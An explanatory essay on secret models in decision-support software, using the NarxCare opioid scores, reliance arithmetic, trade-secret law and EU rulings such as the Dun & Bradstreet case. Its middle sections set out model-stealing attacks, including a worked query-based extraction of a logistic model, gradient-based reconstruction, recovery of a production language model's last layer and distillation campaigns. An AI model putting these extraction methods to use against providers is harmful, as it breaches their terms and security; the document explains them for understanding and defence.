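# Secret models and customer trust in proprietary decision-support systems

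## What these systems are, and what it means to rely on one well

A proprietary decision-support system is software that recommends a decision, such as what price to charge or whether to grant a loan, using a model that the company that built it keeps secret. The user can usually accept or reject the recommendation, but must do so without inspecting the model's inputs, training data, target, code or weights. The user can still see the system's track record, meaning the observed results of its past recommendations.

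Elizabeth Amirault had never heard of a Narx Score, the output of one of these systems, when she went to a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana, in August 2022. She was waiting for an MRI scan before a hip replacement and told a nurse practitioner that she was in severe pain. He answered, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics," as she recalled in KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*.

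The score came from NarxCare, a Bamboo Health product. NarxCare uses US states' databases of controlled-drug prescriptions to condense each patient's record into three-digit numbers. Separate Narx Scores cover narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, and an Overdose Risk Score compares the patient with people who died of accidental overdoses. When KFF Health News asked about the Overdose Risk Score, Bamboo Health did not share its formula or address questions about its accuracy. Clinicians have to decide how much weight to give these scores, and for the Overdose Risk Score, the company has withheld some of the information that would help them decide.

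According to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023), Bamboo Health considers NarxCare exempt from regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration because the product makes no clinical recommendations. The company also warns clinicians never to refuse a drug because of a score alone. By Amirault's account, the nurse practitioner in Fort Wayne nevertheless treated the score as a recommendation and followed it.

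### Four parties

Bamboo Health is the vendor, which builds the system and keeps its workings secret. The customer is the organisation that buys or licenses the system. By the company's own count, hundreds of health care facilities and five of the six biggest pharmacy retailers use NarxCare. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 states have built it into their prescription databases. The nurse practitioner is the user, who receives the output and makes the decision. Amirault is the affected person, whom the decision is about.

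Vendors and customers want different things from disclosure. A vendor wants to reveal enough to sell the product without revealing anything its rivals could copy. A customer such as a hospital will use the system on thousands of cases, so it mostly needs to know how often the system errs on patients like its own and whether next year's version will behave like this year's. It could reasonably accept not seeing the formula if it had a fair test of the system.

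The user's need is narrower and harder to meet, because it concerns one patient. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) gives the example of a man with mild back pain, 17 prescribers in a year and a narcotic score of 671. The company notes that such a history can arise simply because different staff see the patient at the same clinic. A clinician who knows that the prescriber count drove the score can ask about it, but knowing an average error rate would not prompt that question.

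The affected person wants a reason, and a chance to correct it if it is wrong. Patients cannot open NarxCare themselves, as Bamboo Health tells them on its website, and Amirault could only guess that her surgeries and her many doctors had counted against her. Clinicians can end up in the same position. Qlarant, a Maryland company, sells software that flags suspicious prescribing by doctors. Its customers include enforcement agencies, and the affected people are the doctors. Its chief technology officer told KFF Health News that the algorithms are proprietary, that no independent reviewers have examined them, and that some of the output will be wrong, adding, "we try to let our customers know."

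### Secrecy and opacity

Secrecy means that the vendor could disclose how the model works but chooses not to. Opacity means that people cannot understand how the model reaches its output, even if everything is disclosed. Much of the literature uses "opacity" for both. *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes the sociologist Jenna Burrell's scheme, which distinguishes three kinds of opacity: intentional concealment (secrecy, as defined here), technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between high-dimensional mathematics and human reasoning.

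The Overdose Risk Score is secret but not very opaque. Bamboo Health disclosed in 2023 that the model is a logistic regression, a simple statistical method. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the products to a constant, and converts the total z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). The version in the 2023 overview has nine inputs. Anyone who had the weights, the constant and the rule for converting the result to a scale from 000 to 999 could work out a patient's score on a pocket calculator.

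The Narx Score is an example of full disclosure of such a formula, because Bamboo Health publishes a worked calculation. The sample patient has percentile ranks of 77 for number of prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for opioid dose, 0 for sedative dose and 57 for overlapping prescriptions. The weights are 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2, respectively. Dividing the weighted total of 504 by the sum of the weights, 8, gives 63. The last digit is the number of active prescriptions, which is 2 for this patient, so the score is 632.

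A large neural network with published weights is the reverse case. Anyone can download Meta's Llama language models and inspect the billions of numbers inside them, but nobody can tell from those numbers why a model gave one answer rather than another. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) makes the general point that even full access to a model's weights may not reveal what led to a specific output. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that even a person competent to understand such a system in principle may fail in practice, because there are too many connections to go through.

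Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats deliberate concealment as the simplest form of opacity, with a straightforward remedy of making the operator disclose. Disclosure does much less for a system too complex to read. A vendor's secret neural network has both problems. Publishing it would help outside researchers test it, but users would learn little more about the patient they are treating.

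Secrecy can also be partial. A vendor can disclose a model's inputs but not its weights, or publish test results but say nothing about an update. The Overdose Risk Score, as the 2023 overview presents it, is a fair example of this.

| What a vendor can withhold | What outsiders then cannot judge | What Bamboo Health disclosed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Whether something irrelevant or unfair counts | All nine, from state prescription records |
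| Training data | Whether the model has seen people like this one | Over 5,000 deaths and 500,000 other patients, 2013–2016, from an unnamed Midwestern state |
| Prediction target | What the number measures | Unintentional overdose death |
| Weights | Which fact drove a score | Order of importance and rough shares (25–30% for the top input), no coefficients |
| Test results | How often the system is wrong | Summary percentages for the training data and for a second state |
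| Version changes | Whether past experience still applies | A notice that version 2 exists, with separate papers |

Test results can mislead when they are only partly disclosed. For the training data, Bamboo Health reports a precision of 75%, which would mean that three in four of the patients the model flagged had died. It also reports a recall of 57% (the share of deaths the model flagged) and a specificity of 81% (the share of survivors it did not flag). These three figures are consistent only if half the people in the calculation had died. But the training data held roughly a hundred survivors for every death, and at that ratio the same recall and specificity give a precision of about 3%. On the second state's records, the model flagged 63% of those who died and 59% of those who did not, so it barely distinguished between the two groups. The company points out that this sample was small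 and that illicit opioids, which prescription databases do not record, had by then become a much larger cause of death.

Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the score from the 2023 overview, using Californian prescription records and a national set of insurance claims. Their models' precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, compared with the vendor's 0.75. The comparison is loose because they had no overdose deaths to predict and used other outcomes, such as the start of addiction treatment. They suggest that undisclosed inputs, undocumented processing or a flaw in how the vendor assembled its data could explain the gap. A simpler possible explanation is the make-up of the vendor's sample, which could account for much of the difference. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right while the vendor keeps the details secret.

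Version changes deserve more attention than they usually get, because what users learned from the old version may no longer apply. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024), written for Indiana, describes a newer Overdose Risk Score with ten inputs. A history of medication for opioid addiction carries 30% of the weight and being male carries 16%, though neither was among the earlier version's nine inputs. About 14% of the training population scored 300 or more under the old model, and about 47% do under the new one. In one of the manual's examples, a 56-year-old man with a single testosterone prescription in the past year scores 320 because of his age and sex. A clinician who had learned from the old version that 320 was unusual would misjudge his risk.

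### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is acting on its recommendations. The two often occur together, but Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. A nurse practitioner might have little trust in an overdose score but follow it anyway, knowing that the authorities also watch prescribing data. Another might trust the score but still decide based on having known the patient for years.

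A vendor's report that users trust its product shows little about how well they use it. They may still follow its wrong recommendations (overreliance) or reject its right ones (underreliance). In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured these errors directly. They argue that trust scores cannot replace such measurements, since a user may trust a system simply because it agrees with them. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, so the findings should be applied to experienced clinicians or buyers with some caution.

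If a user and a tool reach the same answer, an observer cannot tell whether the user relied on the tool. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define the level of reliance as the probability that the user follows the tool when the user's own judgement differs from it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures reliance the same way. Guo and colleagues also separate two sources of loss that the usual definitions combine: following the tool too often or too seldom, and following it in the wrong cases. Users who cannot tell good advice from bad do best to always follow whichever is more accurate overall, the tool or their own judgement. If that is the tool, they will follow some wrong recommendations, and an observer will count each one as overreliance, even though no other policy available to them would have done better.

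### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose that on a yes/no task the user alone is right 80% of the time, the tool is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 2%. The user has a decision to make only in the remaining 26%, where the two disagree. The tool is right and the user wrong in 18% of all cases (0.9 × 0.2), and the user is right and the tool wrong in 8% (0.8 × 0.1).

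To override is to decide against the recommendation. Let the user override a fraction *a* of the disagreements in which the tool is right, and a fraction *b* of those in which it is wrong. Joint accuracy is then

0.90 − 0.18*a* + 0.08*b*.

Overriding helps only if 0.08*b* is greater than 0.18*a*, that is, if *b* is more than 2.25 times *a*.

| What the user does in disagreements | *a* | *b* | Joint accuracy |
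|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Never follows the tool | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Overrides at random half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 85% |
| Overrides somewhat more often when the tool is wrong | 0.2 | 0.3 | 88.8% |
| Overrides exactly when the tool is wrong | 0 | 1 | 98% |

The user in the fourth row has some ability to spot the tool's mistakes, but would still do better never to override the tool. The threshold of 2.25 is the tool's odds of being right (9 to 1) divided by the user's (4 to 1), so it rises as the tool improves. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, the same user would need a ratio of 4.75.

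How often a user follows the tool does not by itself measure how well they rely on it. The perfect user in the last row follows it in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or 69%. A user who followed it in 69% of disagreements chosen at random would reach only 87% accuracy. It also matters whether the tool and the user make errors independently. If the tool fails only on cases that are too hard for the user as well, the user is never right when the two disagree, and every override does harm.

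Real users can fall well short of the threshold. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right on 75% of the listings. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. They were more likely to override wrong advice (39%) than correct advice (28%). But when a tool is right three times in four, users must override wrong advice at more than three times the rate of correct advice for overriding to improve accuracy. Joint accuracy was between 62% and 67% across the four versions of the display, below the 75% participants would have reached by always following the advice. The experiment had no group working without the tool, so it cannot show whether the advice improved on unaided judgement.

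In general, according to Schoeffer and colleagues, a human in the loop improves on the tool only if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. Users can learn from a good track record that the tool is right 90% of the time, and they can match that accuracy by always following its recommendations. People with automation bias do roughly the same thing without having checked the tool's accuracy. To get anywhere between 90% and 98%, users have to know which recommendations to doubt, and secrecy removes one obvious way of finding out. It remains to be seen whether they can learn when to follow the tool from results alone.

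People who watch a system at work do not reliably learn even its average accuracy. In experiments reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people who checked how a system detected objects in images thought it was getting worse over time, while people who checked how it sorted texts by topic thought it was getting better. Its accuracy was constant in both tasks. For some decisions, there is no result to learn from. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) considers recommendations for which no ground truth exists, and proposes testing whether the advice stays the same when the question changes slightly. The nurse practitioner in Fort Wayne had a related problem, because after refusing to prescribe the drug, he could not find out what would have happened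 if he had.

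## Why vendors keep models secret, and what the law makes them reveal

Bamboo Health publishes the formula behind its Narx Scores but withholds the weights of its Overdose Risk Score, although the same clinicians see both scores. Vendors decide item by item what to keep secret, and a good reason for withholding one item may not apply to another. They usually argue that if they disclosed a model, rivals could copy it and the people it scores could game it. Critics suspect that vendors use secrecy to hide defects and make themselves harder to sue.

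### Copying a small model

A rival does not need the vendor's files to copy a simple model. If it can choose the inputs and see the probabilities that come back, a few queries are enough. Suppose a lender uses a logistic regression, like the Overdose Risk Score, to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay from two features, the number of missed payments in the past year (x₁) and the number of years in the current job (x₂):

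p = 1/(1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)).

The rival does not know the weights w₁ and w₂ or the constant b, but the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equals w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Each query therefore gives the rival one linear equation, and the rival can solve for the three unknowns with three equations.

| Missed payments | Years in job | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
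| 0 | 0 | 0.7311 | 1.0 | b = 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5498 | 0.2 | w₁ = 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7858 | 1.3 | w₂ = 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3 |

The rival can now score any applicant for free. Rounding the answers to whole percentages would not help the lender much, because the same three queries would give approximate weights of −0.79 and 0.33, and more queries would reduce the error.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that, in general, a logistic model with d features takes d + 1 queries to copy. They trained models on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML and attacked them as an outsider would. One Amazon model took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds to copy, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. A service that returns only "approve" or "deny" is harder to copy, because each answer reveals only which side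 of the boundary a case falls on. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues matched such models on more than 99% of possible inputs, using up to 100 times as many queries.

Explanations reveal more about a model than probabilities alone because each one contains more numbers. One common explanation is the gradient, which gives how much the output changes for a small change in each input. For the lender's model, the gradient is p(1 − p) times the weights. At the first row of the table it is (−0.157, 0.059), and dividing by 0.7311 × 0.2689 gives weights of −0.8 and 0.3. The probability returned by the same query then gives the constant. For a model with 1,000 features, a rival would need 1,001 queries that return only probabilities, or one that also returns the gradient.

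Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this result to small neural networks with one hidden layer. They proved that the number of gradient queries an attacker needs depends on the number of hidden units, not the number of inputs. In their experiment on handwritten digits, ten gradient queries produced a copy with 95% accuracy, while an attacker who saw only labels needed 1,000. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) report this comparison in *SoK*, a review of 25 attacks, and found no type of explanation that was unsafe in every setting. In one study, for instance, highlighting an image's important pixels did not help the attacker. They also note that switching explanations off is only a partial defence, since an attacker can sometimes derive them from the predictions.

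The risk that a rival could copy a vendor's model by querying it depends on who can send queries and what inputs they can choose. A rival could recover the nine-input version of the Overdose Risk Score with ten queries if Bamboo Health returned raw probabilities for invented patients. Instead, the company takes the inputs from state prescription records and converts the result to its own scale. A vendor with controls like these has a fair case for keeping its weights secret as well, because publishing them would give rivals the information that the controls protect. The same argument does not justify keeping test results secret, because nobody can rebuild a model from knowing that it misses 43% of overdose deaths.

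A related worry is the privacy of people in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks that use explanations to work out whether a particular record was in the training set, or to reconstruct part of a record. For a model trained on medical histories, this is a legitimate reason to limit outsiders' access to the model and to detailed explanations, but again hardly a reason to withhold error rates.

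### Copying a large model

The algebra does not carry over to large language models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered only the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. That layer turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for each of the tens of thousands of word pieces in the model's vocabulary. The lists of scores can vary in only h independent directions, however many prompts an attacker sends. An attacker who collects more than h lists can therefore work out h and reconstruct the layer, up to a change of coordinates.

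In Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama model, the corresponding layer holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. The methods that recover whole small networks fail on the remaining weights, partly because language models are far larger and take words as input, so an attacker cannot make a tiny change to an input and measure how the output changes. OpenAI and Google also changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack.

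A rival can still copy much of a large model's behaviour without its weights. In distillation, developers collect a strong model's answers and train their own model to give similar ones. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Standard, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Providers forbid this in their terms of service but struggle to stop it, because distillation queries look the same to them as legitimate ones (*DistillGuard*, 2026).

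Distillation also has limits. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that imitation works poorly on long tasks because the student model learns the teacher's answers but not how the teacher recovers from mistakes, so small mistakes add up over many steps. A model that recommends a single price or diagnosis is therefore less protected from copying than an agent that works for hours.

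In September 2026 the dispute over distillation became a diplomatic one. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since late 2024. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and alleged that they used proxy services known as "transfer stations" to get round regional restrictions. The agencies advised American companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

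Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, and the original R1 came out in January 2025. These discrepancies do not refute the general charge. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports Anthropic's own claim that three Chinese laboratories held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

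China's embassy in Washington told CNN that the United States was deliberately attacking China's AI industry by hyping distillation. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the accusations unfounded and credited China's own strength in science. The commerce ministry also denied the charge and said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Officials had been less combative in private talks in Chengdu in July, where they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said distillation was only one reason for their progress, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

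Distillation is not in itself illegal. The American companies had kept the weights of their leading models secret throughout, but they sold access to the models' answers, and rivals used those answers to train their own models. A vendor that fears this kind of copying needs to control who can query its system and how often.

### Gaming

Gaming means changing the inputs to a score without changing the underlying risk. If a lender gives higher scores to people who hold several credit cards, applicants can open more cards without becoming more likely to repay. The score then predicts repayment less accurately, and the lender makes worse loans.

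*Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) describes an experiment in Kenya that measured the damage from revealing how a model works. The researchers built a smartphone app, similar to those Kenyan lenders use to score borrowers, that guessed facts about the phone's owner, such as income, from how the person used the phone. They offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for instance, that they were high earners, and told some of them how the rule worked. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), the first full account of the experiment, reports 1,557 participants.

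Disclosure cut the predictive performance of ordinary rules by 17% on average, but by only 6% for rules the researchers had designed to allow for gaming. To build these, they had paid people to change particular habits, found out which were easy to change, and put less weight on those. Sending more texts was easy, for example, while receiving more calls was harder. (In the 2020 version, the two losses were 23% and about 8%.) So disclosure does lead to gaming that makes rules less accurate, at least where people stand to gain money from it, but a vendor can avoid much of this loss by choosing inputs that are hard to fake.

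Keeping a model secret does not stop people from trying to work out how it works. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions OpenSCHUFA, a German campaign in which people donated their data so that volunteers could reverse-engineer the country's best-known credit score. When a firm hides its rule, applicants act on a guess, and even a nearly correct guess can do more harm than knowing the rule in full.

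Suppose that applicants with a true score of 5 or more are good risks, and that anyone can inflate their score by up to 2 points and will do so to get a loan. A bank that expects this sets its threshold at 7. If applicants know the threshold, everyone from 5 to 7 inflates to 7 and gets the loan, nobody below 5 can reach it, and the bank makes no errors. Now suppose the bank hides the threshold and applicants believe it is 6.8. Those between 5 and 6.8 inflate only to 6.8, and those between 6.8 and 7 do nothing because they think they already qualify. The bank rejects all of these good risks, although their guess was off by only 0.2.

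Ghalme and colleagues call the extra error the price of opacity. They prove a condition under which it is positive, and they found that it could be substantial on a large set of loan requests. Applicants with few social connections to learn from fared worst. Their result assumes that the bank designs its rule for applicants who know it, then keeps it secret. Had the applicants in our example guessed 7.2, the bank would have lost only those between 5 and 5.2. With another threshold, a wrong guess could even correct the bank's own mistakes, making the price of opacity negative. The bank would do better still if it could predict the guesses, but hiding the rule makes them harder to predict.

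Hiding the scoring rule discourages gaming, but it also discourages applicants from becoming better borrowers, an effect that an accuracy figure for today's applicants leaves out. Some inputs affect the risk itself. An applicant who learns that missed payments count heavily may set up automatic payments, which makes them a better borrower and raises their score. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) modelled a firm's choice of whether to disclose its rule and found a broad set of conditions under which disclosure benefits the firm, sometimes by making its predictions more accurate. They also found that disclosure does not always leave the people being scored better off.

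The strength of the gaming argument therefore depends on the product. It is strong for fraud detection, where the people being scored are adversaries who will adapt. It is weaker for lending, where much of what affects a score is already common knowledge. It barely applies to hospital prediction, because a patient has neither the means nor a motive to fake a blood test to look septic. Because the people who might game a score are the ones being scored, the argument does not justify hiding the model from a customer who promises to keep it confidential.

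### Hiding defects and avoiding liability

Vendors do not admit to hiding defects, so evidence for this motive is mostly indirect. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained in 1981 why buyers should be suspicious of silence. If sellers can easily prove the quality of their products, the best ones will do so. Buyers will then assume that the silent sellers are below average, which gives the better ones among them a reason to disclose too. This repeats until only the worst sellers stay silent. The argument fails when sellers have another excuse for silence, such as preventing copying or gaming, because a vendor with a poor model can then give the same explanation as a vendor with a good one.

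Health software offers more direct evidence that some vendors use secrecy to protect their reputations. Some vendors of electronic health records wrote contracts that stopped hospitals from sharing screenshots or speaking publicly about problems. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress barred makers of certified systems from restricting communication about matters that include safety and usability. A ban on discussing safety problems mainly protects a vendor's reputation, though rivals might have learned a little from screenshots. Bamboo Health, however, published its overdose model's poor results from a second state, which a company determined to hide problems would not have done.

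Secrecy also helps vendors in litigation. Someone who claims that a defective product injured them normally has to show what was wrong with it, and a secret model makes that expensive. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive covers injury and damage to property, so it will help patients injured by a misdiagnosis but not borrowers who are refused a loan.

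### What trade-secret law protects

A vendor does not register a trade secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of the same year, the information must meet three conditions:

- Others in the field do not generally know it and cannot readily obtain it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- Its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, such as passwords and confidentiality agreements.

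Model weights easily meet these conditions. Test results might also meet them, since American law has long recognised that knowing what does not work can be valuable to a competitor. Trade secret protection has no fixed term, whereas a patent expires after 20 years and requires the inventor to publish the invention.

Trade secret protection is narrower than vendors sometimes imply. It applies only against people who acquire, use or disclose the secret improperly. People may work the secret out independently, and they may generally take apart or test a product they lawfully hold. Vendors therefore forbid reverse engineering in their contracts, and disputes over model extraction often depend on the terms of service. The law also gives vendors no general right to withhold a model from regulators and courts, and a model shown to them in confidence remains a trade secret.

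### The refused phone contract

In a case from Austria, European judges had to decide how far a trade secret can limit an affected person's right to an explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by its vendor, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that her credit standing was insufficient. According to the legal analysis *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good, so the refusal was hard to understand.

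The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a significant decision about them. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and an Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed that right. The company had neither supplied the information nor properly explained why it could not (Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). But the decision left open what exactly the company had to hand over. The City of Vienna had to enforce it, and the dispute over enforcement went to Vienna's administrative court, which referred the matter to the CJEU in February 2022 (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, 2025). The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025, in Case C-203/22.

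The judges began with the word "meaningful", whose sense varies between the regulation's language versions. They read these senses as complementary, so the information has to be both useful and understandable. They then looked at the surrounding rules, which require companies to inform people in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. Finally, they considered the right's purpose. The GDPR also lets people contest an automated decision and put their point of view, and nobody can contest a decision without knowing how the company reached it.

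The CJEU concluded from this that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because most people could not understand either. The judges suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

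Suppose the lender from earlier requires a 50% probability of repayment and rejects an applicant with three missed payments and less than a year in the job, whom its model gives a probability of about 20%. Sending the applicant the logistic formula and its weights would fully disclose the model but would probably breach the duty. The lender might meet the duty by telling the applicant that one missed payment instead of three would have led to approval, and by explaining what data it used and how. The applicant could then check the number of missed payments and dispute it if it was wrong.

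Attackers have also used explanations of this kind to copy models. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, about 1,000 queries with such explanations produced a copy that matched the original in 93% of cases. But a rejected applicant gets only one explanation, so the risk to the vendor is small unless many applicants pool theirs.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its logic was a trade secret. The CJEU agreed that data protection has to be weighed against other rights, but it did not let the company do the weighing. A company that believes the information contains a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* (Antunes, 2025) suggests that the authority or court might order a summary or a redacted version.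 The CJEU therefore found that the GDPR does not permit an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever a business secret was at stake.

The law firm CMS notes in *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) that the ruling leaves unclear how much a company must show the authority and what safeguards will then protect the secret. The firm expects companies to write fuller explanations to avoid having to disclose their secrets to the authority. It also advises customers who buy such systems to revisit their contracts, since they may have to give an explanation that only the vendor can supply.

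For decision support, the main limitation is that the right covers only decisions a machine makes alone. In December 2023, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a score can count as such a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The vendor's duty to explain therefore depends partly on how its customers' staff use the score. A score that loan officers nearly always follow may be covered, but one they truly weigh against other evidence is not.

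The EU's AI Act partly closes this gap. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision about them on output from certain "high-risk" systems, even if a human makes the final decision. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to CMS, a court had referred questions on this article to the Court of Justice of the EU by March 2025.

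### A secret score in an American court

The United States has no general right of this kind. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, and the Constitution requires public bodies to follow due process. Teachers in Houston relied on due process in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. The school district rated them with EVAAS, software from SAS Institute that estimates a teacher's effect on pupils' test scores, and used low ratings as grounds for dismissal. SAS treated the equations and code as trade secrets, and the district did not check the ratings itself.

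In May 2017 a federal magistrate judge let the teachers' procedural claim go to trial but rejected their other claims. An expert for the teachers had testified that nobody could verify a score without the equations, code and assumptions. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a wrong score, because rerunning the analysis could change other teachers' scores. The judge did not order SAS to reveal anything. He reasoned that if secret scores violated due process, the remedy was to strike down the district's policy and leave the trade secret alone. The parties settled that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

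A year earlier, in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a risk score produced by a secret model, when sentencing offenders. It required a written warning about the score's limits, including its proprietary nature, and forbade judges to make it the determining factor. Neither decision forced the vendor to disclose its model. Both considered how heavily the public body relied on the score, so the legal risk of secrecy fell on the customer.

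### What customers and users can demand

Under the AI Act, vendors of high-risk systems must disclose more to their customers, whom the Act calls deployers, than to affected people. High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring and many medical devices. Article 13 requires instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and the known circumstances that can create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include the system's performance for particular groups and information about its training data. Customers must get enough information to interpret the output, but they have no right to the weights or code. Authorities can obtain the code, but only on a reasoned request and after other ways of checking the system have proved insufficient.

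Article 14, on human oversight, requires vendors to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. It does not specify when users should override the output.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, a European hospital or bank buying a system in December 2026 has to get the same information by contract. The right to an explanation in Article 86 depends on the same classification of high-risk systems, so it too is of little practical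 use until the new dates.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act exempts software that gives recommendations to clinicians from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a professional's decision, and must let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation rather than rely primarily on it. In its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that vendors describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language. The agency generally treats emergency alerts as devices because a clinician with minutes to act has no time to review the basis for them.

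The FDA relaxed parts of this guidance in January 2026. For example, it no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. The condition that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation remains, because Congress wrote it into the statute. A vendor can still keep the basis secret, but its software then counts as a medical device and has to satisfy the FDA, which examines the evidence in confidence. The hospital relies on the FDA's judgement instead of its own inspection, which works only if the vendor goes to the FDA or the agency pursues vendors that do not.

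A separate federal rule covers predictive tools in electronic health records. Since January 2025, developers who want federal certification for a record system have had to give its users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply with it. These include the intended use, the inputs, the training data, the results of any external validation (a test on data from elsewhere) and the schedule for updates. Developers can keep the weights and code secret. For tools that a hospital gets from another company, the record system only has to provide a place to display the information.

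The list gives a hospital most of what it needs to judge a model's track record while revealing little of what a rival would need to copy the model. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed dropping these "model card" requirements as part of a wider plan (HTI-5) to reduce the burden of certification. Comments closed in February 2026, and the requirements remain in force unless a final rule removes them.

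## How users learn from results whether to rely on a system

A user who cannot inspect a system can still learn from its results. After each recommendation, the user makes a decision, sees the outcome, and revises their opinion of the system. This can go wrong if the user never sees the outcome, if the outcome has little to do with the recommendation, or if the user draws the wrong conclusion from it. To tell whether users draw the wrong conclusion, we need a standard for how much a set of results should change their opinion.

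### How far twenty results should move a belief

Suppose a café manager has software that predicts each evening whether the next day will be busy enough to need an extra worker. By closing time the next day, she knows whether the prediction was right, whether or not she scheduled the extra worker. Let p be the share of days on which the software is right. At first she has no strong view of p but thinks values near 0.5 are more likely than values near 0 or 1. A Beta(2,2) distribution describes this belief. It gives each value of p a weight proportional to p(1 − p) and has an average of 0.5.

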